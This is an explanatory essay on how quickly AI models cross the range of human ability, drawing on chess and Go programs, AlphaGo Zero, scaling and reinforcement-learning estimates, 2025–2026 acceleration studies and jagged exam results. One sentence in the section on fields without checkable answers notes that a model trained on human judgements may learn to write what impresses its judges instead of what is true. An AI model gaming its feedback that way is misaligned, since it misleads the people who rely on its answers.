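People may use very little of their brainpower on chess. A brain can work out the path of a ball in a fraction of a second, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compared the brain to a powerful gaming computer that runs only Minecraft, a building game. A child who needs a calculator has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. Strong chess players may have found ways to use more of the brain, while the worst play almost as badly as the rules allow.

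This idea fits the difference between games and ImageNet. Brains evolved to recognise objects but not to play chess, so even the bottom of the human range is high in object recognition. If most of the distance lay below the village idiot, as on Yudkowsky's line, programs should have spent most of their history there. In chess and StarCraft, they spent almost no time below beginner level and then decades within the human range. In image classification, they took at least 14 years to match untrained people and then three more to pass a trained one. Driving is a counterexample, because it also depends on seeing and moving, yet Alexander had the impression in 2017 that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

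The cars may have been better than people at judging distances and worse at coping with ice or animals on the road, which would put their average inside the human range. Alexander was surprised that averages fall there so often. One of his readers replied that people only hold contests that either side might win, and that nobody competes with a computer at compiling spreadsheets. The same selection may bias the list of crossings, because a task that machines mastered almost at once leaves few intermediate scores to plot.

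Alexander's last suggestion was that people really do differ enormously in intelligence, as on the numerical scale in his *Superintelligence FAQ*. As weak evidence, he noted that brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. He compared human brainpower to the size of whales, which grew from horse-sized ancestors in a few million years once evolution had found a design that could grow. But if evolution increased intelligence that much so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, and a wide human range would then be less of an obstacle to fast progress than it seems.

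### Ordinary practitioners and the best

*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion, starts from the claim that in mathematics, programming, fiction and many other fields, the median practitioner is often closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. AI Impacts has figures that support this claim. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the top scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.

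In chess, AI Impacts puts a beginner's rating at 800, an average player's at 1500 and the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. The average player is 700 points above the beginner and nearly 1400 below Carlsen. A program that started at the beginner's rating and gained 43 points a year would take 16 years to reach the average player's and another 32 to reach Carlsen's.

The opening post of *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* guesses that the upper gap in chess is between 10 and 1,000 times the lower one. The ratio depends on the units. In Elo points, the upper gap is 1,382 and the lower gap is 700, so the upper gap is about twice as large. As odds of winning, the gaps are about 2,850 to 1 and 56 to 1, so the upper gap is about 50 times as large. A machine that gains Elo points at a steady rate would take about twice as long to cross the upper gap as the lower one.

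A reader also objected that some of the examples are circular. A famous problem in mathematics stays open only if almost nobody can solve it, so the median person couldn't solve it however narrow the human range was.

### The effect of practice

Much of the gap in chess skill between Carlsen and an ordinary person comes from practice. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* points out that Carlsen has played for several hours a day since the age of five, so a fairer comparison would be with people who have practised as much. The essay argues that people differ far less in how well they learn than in what they have learned. Four hundred years ago, most Europeans could not read, and an observer might have wrongly concluded that most people were incapable of learning to.

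The human range in chess is narrower if only trained people are compared, but it still takes years to cross. AI Impacts quotes 2200 as a professional standard, which is 682 points below Carlsen's record rating. At 43 points a year, crossing that gap takes about 16 years. For Go, suppose that among people who have trained hard, ten stones of handicap separate an unusually weak player from the best, and that doubling the size of a neural network improves its play by one stone. The network would then have to become about a thousand times larger to cross the range.

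People also differ a good deal in how fast they learn. *Critique of Paper* disputes a study that found students' learning rates strikingly similar, arguing that the study's own figures show a twofold difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If learning rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, someone 3 SDs above the median would learn nearly five times as fast as the median student. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) treats slow learning as the basic deficit and low skill as its result. If so, practice can widen the differences between people.

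One experiment compared how quickly people and animals learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The gap between the children and the best learners is 622 trials, almost as large as the 710 between the children and the monkeys. But young children are a poor stand-in for the least able adults, and this is a single study from the 1960s.

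### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind trained a program that passed through the whole human range in Go in about a day and a half. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned from nothing but the rules:

1. A neural network with random parameters looks at a position, estimates how promising each move is and predicts who will win.
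2. A search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations, which usually leads to a better choice of move than the network would make alone.
3. The program plays against itself with the search choosing every move.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the search's choices and to the actual winners. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The program improved smoothly through the human range, but it did not learn skills in the same order as people. It mastered "ladders", capturing sequences that beginners study early, only much later in training.

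AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours of training are the best evidence that a machine can cross a wide human range quickly, but that figure excludes the time people spent designing the program. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more, so about 1,200 points came from research. The first Go program dates from 1968, so AlphaGo Zero built on almost half a century of work. AlphaGo Lee had also already beaten a world champion, so AlphaGo Zero quickly repeated a crossing that earlier programs had made slowly.

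A sudden increase in effort also contributed to AlphaGo's rise. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in October 2015. Developers of language models already spend heavily, so a jump of that size is harder to repeat.

AlphaZero, the next program, is some evidence against Grace's suggestion that a more general method need not progress faster than a narrow one. The same design learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without the decades of separate work that earlier programs for each game had required. But it had to learn each game from scratch, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

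### From games to language models

Like AlphaGo Zero, a language model starts training with random parameters and passes through every lower level of ability before reaching its final one. Employers and governments mostly see finished models, so the pace they experience depends on how much better each new model is than the last. A new model could surprise them, as AlphaGo Zero might have done, only if the best existing system was well below the top of the human range when training began and the new model was above it when training ended.

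Defenders of the view that the human range is narrow sometimes reply that even 49 years is a very short time historically. That is true, but in saying so they give up their prediction of a quick crossing, and decades are long enough for a society to change its laws and schools.

Language models may not take decades, however, because their computing power grows much faster than that of the old chess programs. Computing power that doubles every two years grows about 24 million-fold in 49 years. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimates, language models would see the same increase in under eleven years.

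By Grace's figures, chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of compute. At that rate, the 682 points from professional to best take roughly 3.5 to 7 tenfold increases in compute, and the 2,100 points from beginner to best take roughly 10 to 21. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a language model that improved as chess programs did would cross each range in that many years. By Yudkowsky's count, language models took about five years.

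The gain per doubling is the weak point in this comparison. Each extra move of lookahead multiplied the number of positions a chess program had to search, while language models improve mainly by training larger networks on more text. One training run can also improve a language model at law, programming and translation together, so these skills need not start improving decades apart, as they do in the case Grace described.

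## The view that progress slows once models have absorbed human data

Some writers think that language models reached ordinary human ability quickly because they start with text that people wrote, and that going further should be harder for the same reason. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, produced its own training data by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of its own strength to learn from.

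One participant in the 2025 argument over Yudkowsky's diagram said that models quickly reached roughly human level because developers trained them to emulate people, and that improvement then slowed because "it became a data-quality problem". Anyone can copy examples of ordinary thinking from the internet, but nobody has a comparable collection of brilliant thinking, and turning ordinary examples into brilliant ones is very hard. If this is right, models have spent years between the village idiot and Einstein because of the supply of data, and that time is weak evidence of how far apart the two are in intelligence.

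The same participant said that a single training run takes a network from random parameters to something like human performance in a few months, with the developer supplying only compute and text, whereas each advance from one model to the next takes new research. Someone else suggested that this participant and the critics who saw steady progress agreed about the rate but were judging it over different periods. The participant had also thought that loss might follow an S-shaped curve during training, but withdrew the idea after looking it up.

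Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, guessed in 2026 that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points to a model, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. The range from 3 SDs below the human average to 3 above it covers 90 points, so models would cross it in just under two tenfold steps. But up to this point developers have been distilling human intelligence from human text, and Dearnaley thinks that catching up is always easier. By Hoffmann's rule, each further tenfold step needs about three times as much training data. Five steps would turn Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens into more than 440 trillion, and part of that text would have to be cleverer than anything people have written. In this account models do pass the human range, like Bostrom's train passing Humanville Station, but developers then have to produce new training material, which takes exponentially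 growing resources.

The IQ figures are guesses, but the argument about data depends only on the claim that a model can't get much better than its examples.

### Knowledge in place of reasoning

A related claim is that models make up for mediocre reasoning with enormous knowledge. A model trained on thousands of solutions to a type of problem can often solve the next one without working much out. Another participant in the 2025 discussion, who held this view tentatively, proposed measuring the difference by counting how many examples a learner needs to master something new. People are far ahead by that measure. Someone who took in 20,000 words a day for twenty years would total about 150 million words, and Chinchilla was trained on roughly 10,000 times as many tokens. If extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence would, models that grow mainly in knowledge will cross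 the human range slowly.

Others in the discussion doubted that the comparison proves much. People learn more than programs do from a thousand games of chess, but programs can easily play more games against themselves, so developers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer. Networks that play games are also perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, which are ten to a hundred times smaller than brains, and larger networks learn more from each example. The boundary between knowledge and intelligence is also unclear, because knowing how to solve problems may be a large part of intelligence. The person who made the claim wondered about this too. AI proofs of open problems are some evidence against the claim, because nobody had written those solutions down, although a model might have found them by combining methods it had read about.

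### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, had already attacked the assumption behind these arguments. He thought the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet is plainly not capped at the intelligence of the cleverest person who wrote any of it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The person who made the list might have multiplied 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A model reads 8,633 first and must factor it to predict the primes that follow. With long numbers, factoring takes far more computation than multiplying.

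Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. A chemist who reports that a reaction yielded 62% copied the figure from a notebook, while a model would need to know a good deal of chemistry to predict it. Yudkowsky also argued that a good predictor need not resemble what it predicts, just as a person can foresee how a flint will split without behaving like a flint. He concluded that developers train language models on a task that is harder than being a human.

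Critics in the forum accepted that predicting text has no ceiling at human level but thought he had claimed too much. The example of the primes shows that an ordinary human mind isn't enough to predict text perfectly. It doesn't show that the task is harder than being a human, because being a human has no fixed ceiling of difficulty either. It also doesn't show what a model will learn in practice.

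Training on prediction does reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text, but the reward may be so small that a model uses nearly all its capacity for other things. Suppose that one token in a million is a prime factor that a model must either calculate or guess from a thousand candidates. Guessing adds 6.9 nats to the loss on that token, so learning to factor would reduce the average loss by about 0.000007 nats. The scaling formulas imply that another tenfold increase in compute would reduce Chinchilla's loss by about 0.08 nats.

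What a model can work out also differs from what it writes. A model that perfectly predicted the moves of bad chess players would have to understand their mistakes, but it would still make those mistakes when asked to continue one of their games.

### A chess model that outplayed its sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can outperform the people it imitates. They trained several small transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in written records of human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and another on players up to 1500. They did not give the models the rules or any representation of the board. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model that failed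 to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

The chess model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the Elo formula, which Lichess ratings roughly follow, a player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95%.

They managed this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among the moves it considers likely. If the model gives move i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

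qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the moves. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move and the rest divide evenly among six different blunders, 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and finds the right move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it finds it 73% of the time, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, practically always. The model is in effect taking a vote among the players, and since their mistakes differ, the right move wins.

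The paper proves that, at least in a simplified setting where every player contributes equally, a model that imitates a mixture of players can't outperform the best of them without lowering the temperature, because its result is the average of theirs. With the lower temperature, Stockfish's estimate of the model's average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%. But the improvement was concentrated in a few positions, probably the ones where a single blunder decides the game.

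The vote fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of players choose the same losing move, a low temperature makes the model choose it every time. This may be why the model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its data varied less, so there was less random error to remove. They suggested that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who slips at random, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a careless 2000-rated one. Alternatively, the network may have been too small to play much better than 1500 without seeing the board.

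The same paper proves that a model can also surpass its sources by combining the skills of people who are good at different things. This probably matters more for language models than for chess programs. A model that answers medical questions as well as a good doctor and legal questions as well as a good lawyer will beat both of them on a general exam, although it knows no more medicine than the doctor. So models could surpass every individual in breadth while still depending entirely on what people know. The paper cautions that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

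### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning gives models a source of data that people did not write. On a mathematics problem with a known answer, it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes many attempts at the problem, each with its own line of reasoning.
2. A program compares the final answers with the correct one. For a coding problem, it runs the code instead.
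3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the reasoning in the successful attempts becomes more likely.
4. The improved model moves on to more problems, including some that it could not solve before.

A person has to supply the problem and a way to check the answer, but not the reasoning, so the model can find methods that no person has used, as AlphaGo Zero did. The model does have to succeed occasionally, because training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails.

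The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that training models on checked answers is a very inefficient use of compute. A model learning to predict text gets information from every token, while one learning from a checked answer may generate thousands of tokens and get only a signal of whether the last few were right. Ord estimated that this method yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as prediction does.

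He estimated the returns from OpenAI's published charts for o1, its first reasoning model (a model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering). The charts plotted scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against two kinds of compute. Increasing compute for reinforcement learning 100-fold raised the score from about 33% to 66%. Increasing inference compute, which a model uses while answering, 100-fold raised it from about 20% to 80%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase, or twice as many tenfold increases. The next model, o3, roughly fitted this pattern. Across the two models' training, compute grew 10,000-fold and the score rose from about 26% to 88%.

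Ord then compared this with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. According to earlier estimates, matching the gain from one such jump takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and so about a million times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

Developers had made large gains from reinforcement learning only because they started by spending almost nothing on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the point of equal spending in July 2025.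 Ord expected that further progress would have to come mainly from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

Ord estimated his slope from a handful of charts, mostly from one company and mostly about competition mathematics, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. More importantly, he calculated the return from using more compute with the methods of 2025. Better methods could raise that return, as better algorithms have done in pre-training. His conclusion that progress would slow therefore depends on how fast researchers improve reinforcement learning, which his charts could not show.

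### The pace since 2024

Early results were compatible with Ord's case. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress in 2025. By August, he judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress on software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

The most systematic test for a change of pace is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures:

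| Measure | What it tracks | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Length of task that a model can complete | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Several mathematics tests | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | No |

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and tested how well each predicted the following months. A single straight line would have meant steady progress. On the three measures that sped up, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

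The trend lines on these three measures became steeper, which counts against the prediction that progress would slow near human level. But they steepened when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which is also when the data stopped coming only from people. This timing supports the claim that models would have improved more slowly on human text alone. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because both grew over the same few months.

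WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, is an exception. A program can score the results, so checkable answers were evidently not enough to speed up progress. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training models for such restricted conditions. The record also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected.

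More recent evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

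METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from AI systems helping with the research. If so, Ord could be right about the poor returns to compute and progress could still speed up through better methods. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

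A less dramatic explanation for the doubling is that each company may have sped up only once, when it learned to do reinforcement learning on a large scale. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, points out that the trend for OpenAI's models also became about twice as steep in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025. If each company did speed up only once, the recent acceleration would be a delayed copy of the earlier one and no sign that AI research will keep getting faster, though it still wouldn't amount to a slowdown.

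These measures combine learning from text with everything that comes after it. OpenAI has published data that isolate learning from text. It measured the loss of 13 pre-trained models, before any further training, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

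Progress was slow before 2026, as it would be if models had exhausted human text, but the pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this to engineering trouble at OpenAI, which failed for two years to make larger pre-training runs work and then applied two years of research and accumulated computing power all at once. If gw is right, the rapid improvement that followed may not last. Even if gw is wrong, a model that had already learned nearly everything it could from text should not have improved so sharply at predicting it, unless the newer models owe much of the gain to text that other models wrote. The sample also contains only one company's code, so it may be a poor guide to prediction in other fields.

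None of these records shows a lasting slowdown near human level. According to the strong form of the human-data argument, progress becomes very slow once models catch up with ordinary people, but this has not happened so far in mathematics or programming.

### Fields without checkable answers

Most of the evidence against a slowdown comes from fields where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Lorica (2026) similarly notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's assessment concerns tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve other people and kinds of success that no algorithm can score.

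Dearnaley expects the human-data argument to hold best in fields where answers are slow or difficult to check. He forecasts that AI systems in the early 2030s will be far better than any person at mathematics and programming but less impressive in geology, creative writing and urban planning. A computer can check a million proofs overnight, but testing a geologist's guess about a mineral deposit requires drilling, and it may take twenty years to learn whether a city plan works.

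Developers can use human judgement instead of a checking program. As Demski argued, people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so their judgements can train a model to perform somewhat better than they do. This method stops working when the judges can no longer tell which of two answers is better, and before that point a model may learn to write what impresses them instead of what is true.

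There are already some signs of a gap between how models perform on benchmarks and how they perform in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast lengths were 33 times those recorded by OpenAI and 41 times those recorded by Google. If the gap depends on whether answers can be checked, it could be wider in law or management than in AI companies' research, which is still mostly technical. But the gap might also come from missing context or vague instructions, which better data would not fix.

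## The view that there is no single human level to cross

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after testing it on about thirty exams written for people. Its percentile scores in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) range from the top of human performance almost to the bottom.

| Exam | GPT-3.5's percentile | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, verbal | 63rd | 99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10th | 90th |
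| GRE, quantitative | 25th | 80th |
| GRE, writing | 54th | 54th |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces | below 5th | below 5th |

The GRE is an entrance exam for graduate school, and the Uniform Bar Exam is a licensing exam for lawyers in many US states. Advanced Placement (AP) exams are for secondary-school pupils who take university-level courses. AP exams have only five grades, so OpenAI could give only a range of percentiles for them. Codeforces is a website for programming contests.

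GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the bar exam and none on GRE writing or English literature. Depending on which exam they followed, an observer could have concluded either that models cross most of the human range in one generation or that they had stopped improving.

People who think there is no single human level expect this kind of spread to last. In the 2025 argument over Yudkowsky's diagram, one of them said that models were still well below the village idiot in many important ways and already far past Einstein in others. If so, the time models take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's depends on the ability.

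### The bar exam result

Even on a single exam, GPT-4's percentile depends on who it is compared with. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for the 90th percentile ranking that OpenAI reported. The figure matches a chart of Illinois results for February, but most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, so they are a weak comparison group. GPT-4's percentile is lower when it is compared with other groups.

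| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figure drops between the last two rows because the last row leaves out candidates who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4's total of 298 points beat about 62 of every 100 first-time candidates. About 31 of those 100 scored below 270, and GPT-4 beat 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. Both rows are estimates, because the exam's organisers publish no percentiles and Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve.

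The prompt mattered about as much as the choice of group. GPT-4 reached the 48th percentile of those who passed when Martínez only told it to answer each multiple-choice question, and the 82nd when the prompt also included sample questions with worked answers.

The essay scores are less certain. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays did not report using an official marking scheme or having trained as bar examiners. They compared the essays with good answers from past candidates, but it is unclear what scores those answers had received. Martínez also points out that people sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 effectively had access to its training text.

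### Predicting one ability from another

An employer or a university can learn a good deal about a person from a single exam because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Suppose that scores on two tests follow the bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6, a figure chosen for illustration. The best guess for someone's second score, in standard deviations (SDs) above the average, is 0.6 times the first. A person at the 90th percentile on one test is 1.28 SDs above the average, so their expected score on the other is 0.77 SDs above the average, which is the 78th percentile. About two thirds of such people would score between the 49th and 94th percentiles on the second test. Only about one in 800 would score below the 5th percentile, as GPT-4 did on Codeforces.

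That calculation makes GPT-4 look more unusual than it was. Using the 62nd percentile on the bar exam instead of the 90th changes the figure to about one in 90. The calculation also assumes that the same people took both tests. Many lawyers have never written a program, and a lawyer who entered a Codeforces contest would probably place near the bottom too.

The GRE allows a fairer comparison because the same candidates take every part. With a correlation of 0.6 between verbal reasoning and writing scores, about one in 20 people at the 99th percentile in verbal reasoning would be at or below the 54th in writing. So GPT-4's GRE results were unusual, but many people have similar ones.

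Doing well on hard questions and badly on easy ones in the same subject is stronger evidence of a jagged profile, because a gap in someone's education doesn't produce that pattern. GPT-4 showed some of this pattern in mathematics, scoring 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, an American school competition, and only 30 on the AMC 10, the version for younger pupils. But this is weak evidence, because a version of GPT-4 without access to the diagrams scored 48 and 36, a much smaller gap.

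### Failures on easy tasks

Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues looked for the same pattern systematically in a September 2024 *Nature* study. They tested several model families, including OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA, on tasks such as anagrams, addition and geography, and compared the models' mistakes with how hard people consider the tasks.

*Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (Universitat Politècnica de València, 2024) reports that models made more mistakes on tasks that people find harder, but had no "safe zone", a level of difficulty so low that a model always succeeded. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard tasks, which widened the mismatch with people's expectations. They were also more likely than older models to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. People who checked the results often accepted wrong answers to hard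 questions, even though they could say they weren't sure.

In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted that the discrepancy might shrink over time, but the team concluded that it had not. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), outside experts objected that anagrams and addition are particularly hard for language models, which process text as tokens instead of single letters and digits. They also objected that the models dated from 2023, because the journal had taken more than a year to publish the paper. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist, tried the paper's examples on o1-preview and found that it did much better where GPT-4 had failed. According to the Universitat Politècnica de València release, the problems remained in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both accounts can be right, since a model may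 make fewer mistakes on easy tasks without eliminating them.

Later results support Sutskever's prediction better for text than for images. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked types of confusing sentence by difficulty, and larger models' rankings tended to match people's more closely. Results on word puzzles are more mixed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed "data" and "papa", which people find easily, more than 92% of the time, although both words were in their vocabulary.

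Models also solve some puzzles that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers checked these by hand and found no single cause.

By November 2026 the best models made few mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people can answer, written in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions, the average fell to 85.8%. Chance alone would produce part of that drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four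 answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while the questions were being designed, and on which a failure would look absurd. Their exam is therefore good for finding the easy mistakes that models still make, but it overstates how common such mistakes are in ordinary use. Seventy-three percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

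People still far outperformed models on some visual tasks in 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has 85 questions of 17 kinds, such as counting the faces or the tangled loops in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, a leading model in reasoning and programming, scored 3.5%. The sets of questions that different models solved overlapped only weakly.

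### What people expect after a few answers

People who decide what to use a model for usually try a few questions and generalise from the answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such generalisations. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question.

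The team collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict fairly well. Seeing a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than seeing a right one.

These habits can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users notice the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. They see the second model do multivariable calculus, assume it can do single-variable calculus too, and give it equal amounts of all three. The second model gets a third of its questions wrong, although it can do everything the first can.

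Vafa and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B solved a problem in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. It also worked out who was playing where in a football match and then got an almost identical question wrong.

The team then used BERT's predictions to estimate how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight models. The team's score rises when people are confident about questions that a model gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for users willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, but the worst (0.379) for users who insisted on 99%.

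The second result reflects less badly on GPT-4 than it seems to, because the highest score at that threshold was only 0.392. When mistakes are penalized so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that a model gets wrong. People would have given each of the eight models roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions that it then failed. GPT-4 knew more than the other models, but people were no better at predicting where it would fail.

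### Several scales instead of one

A jagged profile can still be predictable. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced a single measure of difficulty with 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, several branches of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. Their method works in three steps:

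1. A language model rates each question on every scale, following written instructions. A question about what someone falsely believes may demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in mathematics.
2. The researchers run a model on 16,108 rated questions and estimate the level that it has reached on each scale.
3. They compare a new question's demands with the model's levels to predict whether it will succeed.

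In the paper's example, a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales is given a question that requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its level on the second scale is too low, even though its level on the third is much higher than required. Across 15 models, predictions based on the ratings were more accurate than those of the other methods tested, particularly on new kinds of task.

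Zhou and colleagues also found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, whereas models that reason at length before answering were better at logic, mathematics and, perhaps surprisingly, understanding other minds. The order in which models pass people at different tasks will therefore depend on whether developers spend more on size or on reasoning.

### The first task, the average and the last task

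An invented example shows how much this affects the length of the crossing. Suppose that people's ability at each of four tasks spans six SDs, from three below the average to three above. Models gain two SDs a year at every task, so they take three years to cross the human range on each one, but they enter it at different times.

| Task | Year models enter the human range | Year they pass the best people |
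|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 0 | 3 |
| Writing code | 2 | 5 |
| Reading diagrams | 4 | 7 |
| Managing a project | 10 | 13 |

We can date the start of the crossing to year 0, when models first match weak performers on at least one task. The crossing takes 3 years if it ends when models first beat the best people on at least one task, 7 if it ends when their average ability passes that of the best people, and 13 if they must beat the best people on every task.

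One could also measure the crossing from year 10, when models have matched weak performers at everything, and it then takes three years again. Some defenders of Yudkowsky's diagram take roughly this position. They think today's models are not general enough to count as village idiots, so they still expect a fast crossing once a truly general AI exists.

An average can hide large differences between tasks. In year 7, these models are 11 SDs above the average person at recalling facts and 9 SDs below at managing a project. Their average across the four tasks is 3 SDs above the average person, level with the best people. Averaging percentiles instead puts the same models at only about the 75th percentile, because percentiles stop at 100 and so high scores on other tasks can't make up for the failure at managing projects.

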